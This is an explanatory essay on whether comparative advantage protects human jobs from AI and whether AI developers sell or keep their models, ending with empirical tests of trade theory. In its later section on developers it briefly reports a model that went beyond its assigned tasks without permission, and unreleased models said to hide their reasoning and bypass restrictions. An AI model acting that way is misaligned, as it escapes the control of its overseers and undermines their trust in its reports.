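Steve Newman raises three objections to Smith in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. One is the overhead of hiring people. He thinks an AI will often finish a job in less time than he would need to explain it to a person, not counting the time spent finding the right person and agreeing on a price. He also expects AI to do better work from the same inputs. Nobody would choose a human surgeon over an AI with a higher success rate, for example, or a human van driver over an AI that drives more safely. Finally, he expects jobs to change faster than people can learn them.

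A reader replied that AI time would be too valuable for ordinary jobs, because all the available AIs would be working on problems like fusion and curing disease. Customers would then put up with a person who is slower and harder to deal with.

The reply works when the customer does the explaining. Suppose she values her time at $60 an hour and needs 20 minutes longer to explain a job to a person than to an AI. Hiring the person costs her an extra $20 of her time, so she will do so if the AI charges at least $20 more than the person. As compute gets more expensive, more customers will make the same choice. But when an AI does the explaining and checking, a higher price for its time raises the cost of supervising the person in the same proportion as the cost of having an AI do the work. In the table, the person's pay reaches zero at ten minutes of supervision whether AI time is cheap or expensive.

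Newman and Smith later discussed the essay in emails that Newman (2024) published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. They agreed on the conditions about compute and energy that Smith stressed again in 2026, but they did not discuss transaction costs.

### When steps are linked

Portugal can import its cloth without changing how it makes wine. The steps of a job are often harder to separate, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Econlib describes the right division of labour as a constant reallocation of tasks between people and machines, but every reallocation requires someone to hand over unfinished work.

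Demirer and colleagues model a job as a sequence of steps, all of which have to succeed. A person can do a step by hand in m minutes. Alternatively, she can have an AI do it, which takes her a minutes per attempt to write the prompt and check the result. If the AI succeeds with probability q, she needs 1/q attempts on average. Taken by itself, the step should go to the AI when

a / q < m.

The model counts only human time and treats running the AI as free. Demirer and colleagues say that the person has the comparative advantage in a step when doing it by hand takes less time than using the AI.

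An AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row while the person checks only the last result. They call this a chain, and it takes her

a (for the last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

minutes on average. Each added step makes the whole attempt more likely to fail, but the person no longer has to check the steps in between.

In their example, a job has three steps. Their numbers have no unit, so minutes are used here.

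| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Average time with AI | Better done by, taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | Person |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | Person |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | AI |

If each step goes to whoever does it better alone, the job takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the end result, each attempt takes her 4 minutes and succeeds 26 per cent of the time. She needs 3.9 attempts on average, or 15.6 minutes. The AI now does step 2, even though it fails at that step seven times out of ten and she could do it by hand in about half the time.

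Most of the time saved comes from step 1. The AI nearly always gets it right, but checking it takes as long as doing it, so using the AI saves no time if someone has to check the result before step 2 begins. That check would be required if a person did step 2. The AI would be given step 2 only if it also did step 1. If step 1 were done by hand and the AI did steps 2 and 3 as a chain, the total would be 39.8 minutes, which is longer than assigning each step separately.

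Proposition 1 in the paper generalises the example. However large the person's advantage in a step, there are neighbouring steps that would make it cheapest to give that step to the AI. Making the AI more reliable at any of the three steps never returns that step to the person. The proposition holds the rest of the job fixed, so it does not prove that the AI does the step in the best arrangement of the whole job.

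Ricardo's theorem still holds, because it is about goods that the two sides can trade separately. In this example, assigning the whole chain to one side costs least, and the AI is better at the whole chain. But the example undermines forecasts that list the tasks people are relatively good at and assume people will keep them.

The example also assumes a person can judge all three steps from the final result. If checking the whole chain took more than about 9 minutes per attempt instead of 4, the chain would take longer than assigning each step separately. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains may take longer to check, but leave this out to keep the model simple.

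The order of steps can also keep AI out of a job. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two steps it does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the job takes 24.2 minutes. If a step it does badly separates them, the best arrangement is for people to do every step, which takes 28 minutes, at least until AI becomes more reliable.

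Demirer and colleagues tested the model against data from Anthropic on which tasks people use its AI for. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI was also more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it did. A language model supplied the order of tasks within occupations, but the clustering also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These results fit Demirer and colleagues' model, although they could also arise if people in some lines of work take up AI more readily.

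In the model, every chain ends with a person checking the AI's work, which guarantees people some work. An AI that could reliably check its own results would not need to stop for a person at any step. It would give a person a step only if the help saved more than it took to describe the unfinished work and check what came back.

### When one weak step spoils the product

Newman's objection about quality is strongest where one mistake can ruin the whole product. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one lowers the value of the whole product. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

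Suppose a product is worth $10,000 if all ten of its steps succeed and nothing otherwise. A person gets a step right 80 per cent of the time and an AI 99 per cent. The table shows the product's average value depending on who does the tenth step.

| Tenth step done by | People do the other nine steps | AI does the other nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $1,074 | $7,308 |
| AI | $1,329 | $9,044 |
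| Loss from using a person | $255 | $1,736 |

The same person making the same mistakes costs almost seven times as much when she works among AIs as when she works among people. If the AI can do her step for less than $1,736, its owner would not give her the step even if she worked for free. Hiring more people would not help either. In Ricardo's example, 100 English weavers could produce as much cloth as 90 Portuguese weavers, but *O-Ring Theory*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the theory assumes several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker.

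Kremer concludes that highly skilled workers will work with one another and that wages will rise steeply with skill. By the same reasoning, AIs would work mostly with other AIs. People could still trade with AIs' owners by making whole products among themselves and selling them, but few people would have jobs in production that AIs mostly carry out.

The same multiplication supports Krier's point that people become more valuable while there is still a step that AI can't do. If only a person can do the tenth step in the example, raising her success rate from 80 to 90 per cent adds $134 to the value of the product when people do the other nine steps, but $914 when AI does them. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker whose other tasks go to machines can spend more time on the ones she keeps, and do them better. They find that labour income can rise when AI automates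 only part of a job, so they expect forecasts that simply add up the tasks exposed to AI to overstate job losses. Their result concerns partial automation, whereas Smith's argument is meant to hold even when AI does every task better.

### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, agrees that we don't, but disputes the usual explanation that ants have nothing to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes or the outsides of skyscrapers. She guesses that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 of food a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while human cleaners in the United States cost around $35 an hour.

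In her view, the obstacle is communication, as in the earlier comparison with mosquitoes. People can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, and an ant may not remember an agreement it made five minutes ago. Both sides would benefit from even a simple deal in which the ants left the house in exchange for honey in the garden. AI systems can talk to people, so the main reason we don't trade with ants does not apply to them.

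Grace also acknowledges that ants can do things people can't, so their help would be worth a lot of explaining, but once AI can do everything people do, the same isn't true of people. A person's help is then worth at most the compute-equivalent wage, and explaining the work has to cost less than that. Grace replies that even someone with no skills can offer to move out of the way, but payment for leaving would not give anyone a job.

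### Whether AI makes people cheaper to deal with

AI may also reduce the cost of dealing with people. A language model can write instructions in many languages and answer questions at any hour, and it uses hardly any compute while it waits for a reply. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that AI can change how firms divide work into jobs without automating any of it, by reducing the context lost between workers. In the earlier example, if explaining and checking took one minute of AI time, the person could earn up to $18 for the task.

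But AI may get faster at the task as well. If it became ten times faster, it could do the work in one minute, and spending one minute on supervision would again save it no time. For transaction costs to matter less, AI's ability to supervise people would have to improve faster than its ability to replace them. People would also have to compete with other AIs as partners, including copies that already know the job and need no explanation.

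Supervision takes up the smallest share of time on large, self-contained jobs with results that are easy to check. If an AI has to spend twelve minutes supervising a person, that is too long for a task it could do itself in ten minutes, but only 2 per cent of the time it would need for a ten-hour job. An employer can also spread the cost of training over years if the job stays the same, though this is less likely if jobs change as fast as Newman expects. People therefore seem more likely to keep whole jobs or businesses than single steps in work that AI mostly does.

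Checking AI's work could become one of those jobs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automation keeps getting cheaper, while verification remains limited by human time and experience. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. Human checkers would then be worth their cost because they catch errors that AI misses. But Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to profit from using AI whose work nobody has verified, since others bear much of the risk.

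Human review can also make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, and so count the same information twice. In the model, above a certain level of AI capability, the AI alone decides better than a person with its help. If they share most of their information, this can happen as soon as the AI is more capable than the person. The result depends entirely on the double counting, so training or software that helped people identify what was new in the AI's advice would keep them useful for longer.

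## Whether AI developers sell their models or use them themselves

AI developers can sell access to a finished model or use it to run businesses themselves. They usually sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Krier expects developers to specialise in making models and to leave most other business to customers who know it better.

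A developer can depart from that prediction through vertical integration, which means taking on a stage of production that it could leave to a supplier or a customer. An AI developer does this when, for example, it sells a finished coding tool in competition with customers who build coding tools on its model. It can also choose internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it.

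### Why a developer might leave other business to its customers

Companies that own shopping centres usually let the space to shops instead of running the shops themselves. If such a company opened its own café, it would lose the rent a café owner would have paid, so it would gain only if it could earn more from the space than the best tenant could. That is unlikely if it has no experience running cafés. Even if it could run a better café than any tenant, its managers might earn more by spending their time on another shopping centre.

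AI developers have similar reasons to sell their models. A drug company knows how to run clinical trials, and a bank has a licence and depositors. IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI* describes a partnership to build Anthropic's Claude models into IBM's own software. IBM already has business customers whom Anthropic would otherwise have to win itself.

A developer's own business also uses compute that the developer could have sold. Suppose a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $12 billion a year and the developer keeps 70 per cent of its sales revenue as gross profit, which is close to outside estimates for Anthropic in spring 2026. Each gigawatt then brings in $40 billion a year from customers. If the developer can sell all its capacity, running a business that earns $1 billion a year before compute costs is worthwhile only if the business needs less than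 25 megawatts. If the developer could rent more capacity at cost, the limit would be 83 megawatts. Using idle capacity that it had already paid for would cost it almost nothing.

A developer that is short of compute therefore does best by running the few businesses that earn the most per unit of compute and selling only the rest of its capacity.

### When sharing an advantage destroys it

Financial trading is the clearest case for keeping a model rather than selling it. Suppose bitcoin costs 1 per cent more on one exchange than on another, and traders can buy $100 million of it a year on the cheaper exchange and sell it on the other. If only one firm knows about the gap, it earns $1 million a year. If other firms find out, they compete for the same trades and the gap narrows. The table assumes that the gap shrinks in proportion to the number of firms.

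| Firms using the strategy | Price gap | Profit of all firms together | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 | 0.2% | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The firm that found the gap can't make up its loss by charging for the information. Even if one buyer paid the firm its whole profit, the firm would end up with $500,000 instead of $1 million. A developer whose model could find such gaps would lose money in the same way by selling access to traders. But two hospitals can use the same model to read scans without making it less useful to each other, so the developer can sell to both.

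People who favour keeping models in-house put the trading industry's revenue at about $200 billion a year, and some think a developer could build an internal trading firm that earned at least $1 billion within a year. That would add little to what developers already earn by selling their models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in March 2026 at $30 billion. A developer could also trade and still sell its model for everything else, perhaps by offering outsiders a version that is worse at trading.

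AI developers also face practical obstacles to using their models themselves. Models in 2026 are not reliable enough to trade unsupervised, because other traders quickly take advantage of a badly chosen price. AI developers employ many former traders but have far less experience of running a drug company. They could hire people with that experience, but this takes time, and the developers would still need customers and licences.

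*More money with less risk*, an essay from the time of GPT-3.5, applies the argument to almost every industry. It estimates that a programmer who charged $100 an hour and wrote 400 lines a day cost $2 a line, while GPT-3.5 wrote a line for $0.00002. The essay argues that a developer with a model good enough to replace the programmer should sell finished software instead of access to the model, because it would earn more and avoid giving spammers and hackers a tool or inspiring imitators. But the developer could charge close to $2 a line only while nobody else had such a model. Once rivals did, competition would lower the price of software too.

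### How a developer's lead changes the choice

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, argues that a developer's best strategy depends on how far ahead it is. One or two developers with a long lead should sell their models at a high markup. If several developers are level, they should make their money from products built on the models. A developer with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic had at the time, might do best by keeping its newest model to itself and using it to build products competitors cannot match.

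The advice for a long lead is open to question. In principle, the only supplier of a superior model could charge each customer nearly the model's full value to them, and would then gain nothing by doing the customer's work itself. In practice, the supplier doesn't know what each customer would pay, and customers can use a model's answers to train a competing one (distillation). In trading, customers would also compete away most of the value before the developer could charge for it. A longer lead makes selling more profitable, but it also makes keeping the model more profitable wherever these problems are serious.

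A short lead can make both selling a model and using it internally less attractive. If models that anyone can download catch up within six to twelve months, customers who can wait will not pay much extra for the best model. The developer also has only those months to use its advantage. That may be long enough to profit from a trading strategy, but not to bring a new drug through years of trials.

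### What AI researchers expect

Developers may have the most to gain by keeping models to themselves when those models speed up AI research, since a competitor could use them to catch up. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release such models. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

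Twenty gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six said that it would depend on the company or on governments, or gave some other mixed answer. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for a broader expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. The interviewees gave these reasons:

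| Reasons to keep the models | Interviews | Reasons to release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead of competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited compute | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Preventing misuse and copying | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | | Value of specialised uses outside the company | 4 |
| | | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

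Smith expects limited compute to protect people's jobs, but it could hurt AI developers' customers, because a developer may get more value from using its compute for its own research. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a customer would have to offer the developer more than $1 million for that compute.

Few interviewees made the argument from comparative advantage. A researcher at a leading AI company put it most clearly, saying that developers had strong incentives to trade because they knew far less about every field other than AI.

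The study is more useful for the reasons it collected than for its count of ten against four, because its interviewees are not a representative sample of the profession. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on topics such as the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster. A single author devised the categories of reasons, and Claude sorted the interviewees' predictions.

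Stix and colleagues expect the same incentives to make developers sell less of their best AI. They acknowledge that their evidence from before 2025 is thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, but this was a delay before selling the model rather than a decision to keep it. According to Field and colleagues, OpenAI spent that time on safety research, risk assessment and further development.

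### Models of integration

A developer that sells both a model and its own applications may be tempted to give rival applications worse service, such as slower answers or fewer features. Suppose it earns $10 a month in access fees from each user of a rival's coding tool and $30 from each user of its own. If it slows down the rival's tool, it gains $20 a month for every user who switches to its own. But the rival may respond by moving some users to another developer's model, and the first developer loses $10 a month for each of them. Slowing down the rival's tool is profitable if more than one user switches for every two who are moved to the other model.

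Besanson models this choice with one supplier and a number of identical rivals. The supplier gives its own application better service when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is what the supplier gains by attracting users. There, α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's market share. The right side is the fee income the supplier loses, where p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a rival stays in the market, q is the quality of service rivals receive, and η measures how strongly ρ depends on q.

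The formula is more useful than Besanson's estimates for particular companies. Under the baseline cost assumption, the difference in service equals the left side minus the right. Besanson reports a difference of 0.27 for Google, but with the values given, the left side can't exceed about 0.08 at any market share. The assumption of a single supplier also matters, because customers who can easily switch between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have some protection.

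The model still explains why a developer might treat some customers as partners and others as competitors. Anthropic got about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses and API customers in early 2026, so it had little reason to put them off to promote its consumer app. It has more reason to favour its own coding tool, Claude Code, which competes with tools that run on Anthropic's models. Besanson found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic had favoured Claude Code in this way.

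Besanson adds that a supplier can reserve a superior model for itself and chosen partners. Other customers then can't catch up by using the ordinary model more skilfully, and the advantage lasts as long as the supplier withholds the better one. Besanson accepts that withholding a dangerous model may still benefit society.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a developer and a firm that builds applications would earn more by merging. In the first of two periods, the application firm uses the only model available and learns how to adapt it. In the second, a rival offers an equally capable model. A merged firm pays no fee for its own model, so it invests more in the application and learns more. But it has to keep using its own model even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

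With the parameters from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, their formulas give the two firms a joint profit of 43.4 if they stay separate and 31.3 if they merge, assuming that experience does not make later work cheaper. Merging becomes more profitable once experience from the first period reduces the merged firm's cost of adapting its model by more than about 44 per cent. So merging can be a mistake when other developers keep releasing better models, unless the merged firm remains free to use them. Merging would be more attractive if the developer's own model stayed superior, a case that Xu and colleagues leave out.

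### Why falling prices could push developers into applications

Competition may push developers into their customers' markets even if they have no special talent for those markets. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that prices for model access will fall towards the cost of running the models. When firms sell the same thing and customers can switch freely, any firm that charges more than its costs can lose customers to one that charges slightly less. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models fit this description unusually well because the leading ones perform similarly, cost similar amounts to train, and are easy to swap.

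This would prevent developers from recovering the industry's investment. Narayanan and Kapur use an estimate that investment in AI infrastructure will reach $4–8 trillion by the early 2030s. To earn that back over five years at a net margin of 5 per cent, the industry would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year. They consider a lasting monopoly unlikely and therefore expect developers to sell applications and services, which are harder for customers to leave than a model. An agent that has worked with a company's staff for a year knows their documents and habits, and a replacement would have to learn them.

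The argument assumes that developers have enough compute to take one another's customers. As long as chips are scarce, a developer that cuts its price can't serve many more customers, so prices can stay well above cost. SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to keep profit margins high, whereas Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage is temporary. They acknowledge that Microsoft and Google already have the business customers that OpenAI and Anthropic want, and can add AI to software those customers pay for.

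If Narayanan and Kapur are right, developers will enter other businesses even where they have no comparative advantage, because those businesses have less price competition. Customers could still buy AI, but more of it would come as finished products from companies that compete with them.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Developers have expanded into applications, especially in software. ChatGPT brought in about two thirds of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, according to Besanson. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in May 2025, was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Anthropic has since launched Claude Design and, in June 2026, Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as perhaps the first product from a major AI company designed to work like an employee. OpenAI has launched Frontier, a platform businesses use to build and manage AI agents.

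Outside software, developers have mostly worked with existing firms. Narayanan and Kapur report that AI companies send engineers to work with customers and partner with consultancies, as Anthropic has with PwC. Microsoft has added Claude to its Copilot assistant and invested in Anthropic. But Anthropic has taken a step towards a business of its own by buying Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs. There are only rumours that any developer trades on financial markets with its own model.

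Developers have also limited access to some of their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic said cybersecurity risks made the model too powerful for a public release. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reported this explanation and asked whether the real reason was a lack of compute.

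R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) gives some reasons to think compute was at least part of the explanation. In March, OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora and said it needed the chips for coding, business customers and an unreleased model. Three days before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic stopped customers from using Claude subscriptions with outside agent programs such as OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully" and that Anthropic had not designed subscriptions for that kind of use.

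By October, gradual release had become common. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference. Xataka adds that limiting access protects a developer's lead. OpenAI had just stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked the campaign partly to people connected with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

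The table sets the reasons companies gave, or that journalists reported, beside other possible motives.

| Restriction | Stated or reported reason | Possible commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for about 50 partners | Cybersecurity risk | Too little compute to serve everyone |
| No Claude subscriptions for outside agent programs | Limited capacity | Less competition for Anthropic's own tools |
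| Argon for selected cybersecurity workers | Further safety tests | Making the model harder to copy |
| No launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model went beyond its assigned tasks without permission | None obvious, since OpenAI lost sales |

Developers have continued to sell their models widely. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba launched eight models between 9 and 18 November 2026 and restricted only one, Mythos 5.2, to approved organisations. It has the same price and underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, but fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. In this case Anthropic limited certain uses of its top commercial model and sold it widely for other uses, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

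One of those limits resembles what the interviewed researchers predicted. Xataka reports that the previous version, Fable 5.1, also had safeguards against its use in developing AI models. Such safeguards could protect the public from AI that improves too quickly, but could also protect Anthropic from competitors.

Prices have fallen as well. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports the same cut for Opus 5.5 and cuts of up to half for two OpenAI models. Narayanan and Kapur's argument predicts this, but the cost of running models has also been falling, so lower prices do not show that profit margins are shrinking.

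In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of keeping the best AI for the company. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview quoted by Big Technology. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far stronger than those on sale, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and relayed in unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Staff were reportedly debating whether to keep the strongest models internal or offer them only for certain uses.

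The reported reason was safety, because some of the models hid their reasoning and bypassed restrictions. Some employees feared that managers would put commercial interests first, which here would presumably mean releasing the models. OpenAI said that stricter safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company did not guarantee safety, and that it would delay a release if necessary, even at a financial loss. Neither company had decided to stop releasing new models.

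So far, developers' conduct fits Narayanan and Kapur's prediction best. Developers sell their models to almost anyone while competing with some of their customers in software. Krier's division of labour has held up better in other industries, where developers still rely mainly on firms that have the customers and know-how. There is little evidence that developers keep models to themselves mainly because using them alone would be more profitable. Safety concerns, scarce compute and a wish to stay ahead can also lead them to limit a release. A developer that kept a model it considered safe, despite having enough compute to serve every buyer, would be stronger evidence of a profit motive for keeping it.

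## How well comparative advantage predicts what countries trade

The forecasts about AI developers and human workers borrow a theory that economists have tested mainly on trade between countries. Even there, the theory is difficult to test because it ranks goods by what they would cost each country without trade, and almost every country trades. MIT's *14.581 International Trade Lecture 6* (2013), a set of lecture slides, adds that a country that specialises completely stops making some goods, so nobody can measure how well it would make them.

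### British and American exports

In 1951 the British economist Donald MacDougall published a test that used output per worker instead of autarky prices. American factory workers earned about twice as much as British ones in 1937, so by Ricardo's reasoning, American goods should have been cheaper in industries where an American worker produced more than twice as much as a British one, and British goods cheaper in the rest.

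Twenty of MacDougall's 25 products fitted the rule, and those twenty made up 97 per cent of the sample by value. The United States exported more motor cars and pig iron than Britain, while Britain exported more cement and woollens, although output per worker was higher in the United States for all four.

MacDougall compared American and British exports to the whole world because the two countries sold little to each other; about 95 per cent of American exports went elsewhere. According to MIT's slides, the rule need not hold once there are more than two countries. The slides also cite a more serious objection, that simple models of supply and demand predict the same pattern. A firm with lower costs usually sells more, whether or not comparative advantage explains its lower costs. A stricter test would check whether getting better at one product can reduce a country's exports of another by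 drawing away workers and raising wages. According to the slides, nobody had tried this by 2013.

MacDougall (1952), in *British and American Exports*, compared prices with quantities for 109 manufactured products in 1934–38. Across products, a 1 per cent lower American price relative to the British price tended to go with American exports that were at least 3.5 per cent higher relative to British exports. But when the two countries charged the same price, the United States sold only about half as much as Britain. In 1937 it sold 22 per cent as much as Britain in Commonwealth countries and 136 per cent as much elsewhere, probably partly because Commonwealth countries charged lower tariffs on one another's goods. Relative prices therefore helped to predict which products each country sold most of, but politics and old business ties influenced who bought them.

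Golub and Hsieh (2000) repeated the productivity test for 39 manufacturing sectors between 1972 and 1991, comparing the United States with seven other rich countries. In nearly every case, higher relative productivity went with higher relative exports, but the effects were small. In the comparison with Japan, a sector with 10 per cent higher relative American productivity had about 3 per cent higher relative American exports. Depending on the country and the measure, productivity explained between 1 and 22 per cent of the variation in exports between sectors. For France, two of the three measures gave a negative relationship, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

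### Deardorff's general law

With two goods, the theory predicts exactly which one a country will export. With many goods it doesn't. Deardorff (1980), in *The General Validity of the Law of Comparative Advantage*, proved a weaker statement that survives any number of goods and countries, as well as tariffs and transport costs. On average, countries export goods that were relatively cheap at home in autarky and import goods that were relatively expensive. In symbols,

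p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + … + pₙTₙ ≤ 0,

where p is a good's autarky price and T is the country's net exports of it, which are negative for imports. At autarky prices, then, a country's imports are worth at least as much as its exports.

The proof has three steps. First, a country does at least as well with trade as without it, so the goods it consumes with trade must cost at least as much at autarky prices as those it consumed in autarky. If they cost less, people would have bought them in autarky. Second, competing producers in autarky already made the most valuable output they could at autarky prices, so what the country produces with trade can't be worth more at those prices. Third, net imports are the difference between what the country consumes and what it produces, so their value at autarky prices is zero or more.

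The law says nothing definite about any single good, as an invented example shows. Each good costs $1 on the world market.

| Good | Autarky price | Net exports | Value at autarky prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | $0.50 | 20 | $10 |
| Wine | $0.90 | −10 | −$9 |
| Corn | $1.10 | 10 | $11 |
| Coal | $1.50 | −20 | −$30 |
| All goods | | 0 | −$18 |

The country imports wine, although wine was cheaper at home than abroad before trade began, and it exports corn, which was more expensive. This could happen if sheep and vines need the same hillsides, so that exporting more woollen cloth makes wine more expensive at home. Cheap foreign coal might also put miners out of work, and some might take up farming, making corn cheaper. The law still holds because the large trades in cloth and coal outweigh the small ones in wine and corn.

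Deardorff had to rule out export subsidies, because a large enough subsidy can make a country export anything. He also had to rule out increasing returns to scale.

### Japan's opening to trade

To test the law of comparative advantage directly, economists need a country's prices from before it opened to trade and a record of what it traded soon afterwards. Japan is the best case they have found. For more than 200 years its rulers allowed in only a few Dutch and Chinese ships. Western powers then forced it to open its ports in July 1859, under treaties that capped tariffs at 5 per cent. Bernhofen and Brown report that by 1869 the real price of silk products, Japan's main export, had doubled, while the prices of many imports had fallen by 30 to 75 per cent.

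Bernhofen and Brown (2004), in *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, valued Japan's net exports at autarky prices for each year from 1868 to 1875. The total was negative in all eight years, as Deardorff's law predicts. Japan had hardly begun to import foreign technology by then, so changes in its methods of production are unlikely to explain the result.

The same sum also gives an upper limit on what Japan gained. It equals the gain in Ricardo's model, where opportunity costs are constant, but overstates the gain if opportunity costs rise as a country specialises. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, put the sum at about 0.22 gold ryō per person a year. Nobody recorded national income in the early 1850s, so they estimated it in several ways, which put the upper limit at between 5.4 and 9.1 per cent of income.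 They conclude that Japan gained at most 8 or 9 per cent. An earlier estimate of 65 per cent had relied on urban wages and included years when Japan was already importing Western technology.

Bernhofen and Brown's study of Japan's opening to trade is probably the cleanest test of comparative advantage, but its result depends heavily on two products. About two thirds of the measured gain comes from woollens and muskets, which Japan did not produce. Bernhofen and Brown inferred their autarky prices (the prices before Japan opened to trade) from the few that Dutch and Chinese traders had brought in. The goods with directly recorded autarky prices account for only about a sixth of the gain, and in 1868 and 1872 their combined contribution has the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts.

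Not everyone in Japan gained. One historian estimates that imported cotton cloth and yarn moved up to a fifth of the mostly rural workforce out of cotton textiles and into other work. Another estimates that the real wages of urban day labourers halved.

### Crops and laboratory markets

In farming, researchers can estimate how well a country would produce goods it does not produce. Agronomists at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization use soil, climate and terrain to estimate how much of each crop a plot of land could yield, including crops nobody has grown there. In 2012 Arnaud Costinot and Dave Donaldson used these estimates for 17 crops in 55 countries to calculate how much of each crop a country would grow if every plot went to its most valuable use at current prices. They then compared this with what the country actually grew.

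If the theory were exact, actual output would rise in proportion to predicted output, giving a slope of 1 when both are in logarithms. MIT News reports a slope of 0.212, with a margin of error of 0.057. Doubling a crop's predicted output was therefore associated with about 16 per cent more actual output. The relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far weaker than the theory implies. Farm subsidies, the cost of getting crops to market and errors in the yield estimates would all weaken it.

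Laboratory markets give a similar result. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Patterns of International Trade*, Noussair, Plott and Riezman (1995) set up small economies with some features of international trade. The participants moved towards the pattern of trade that comparative advantage predicts.

### Trade and abundant resources

Ricardo took differences in productivity between countries as given. The Swedish economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin proposed a different source of comparative advantage. In their theory, every country can use the same methods of production, but countries have different amounts of land, labour and capital. Whichever of these is abundant in a country is cheap there, so the country exports goods that need a lot of it. For example, a country with plenty of land exports wheat, and one with plenty of workers exports clothing.

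Economists usually test a later version of the theory, which treats trade in goods as indirect trade in the factors used to make them. It predicts that

net exports of a factor = the country's supply − (its share of world spending × the world's supply).

A country with 15 per cent of the world's capital and 10 per cent of world spending should therefore export goods containing the services of 5 per cent of the world's capital, after subtracting what its imports contain.

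The first major test found the opposite of what the theory predicted. In 1953 Wassily Leontief used a table of the American economy in 1947 to calculate the labour and capital needed to produce a million dollars' worth of exports and a million dollars' worth of domestic goods that competed with imports. The United States had more capital per worker than any other country, so its exports should have needed more capital per worker than the goods that competed with imports. Exports needed about $14,000 of capital per worker, while the goods that competed with imports needed about $18,200.

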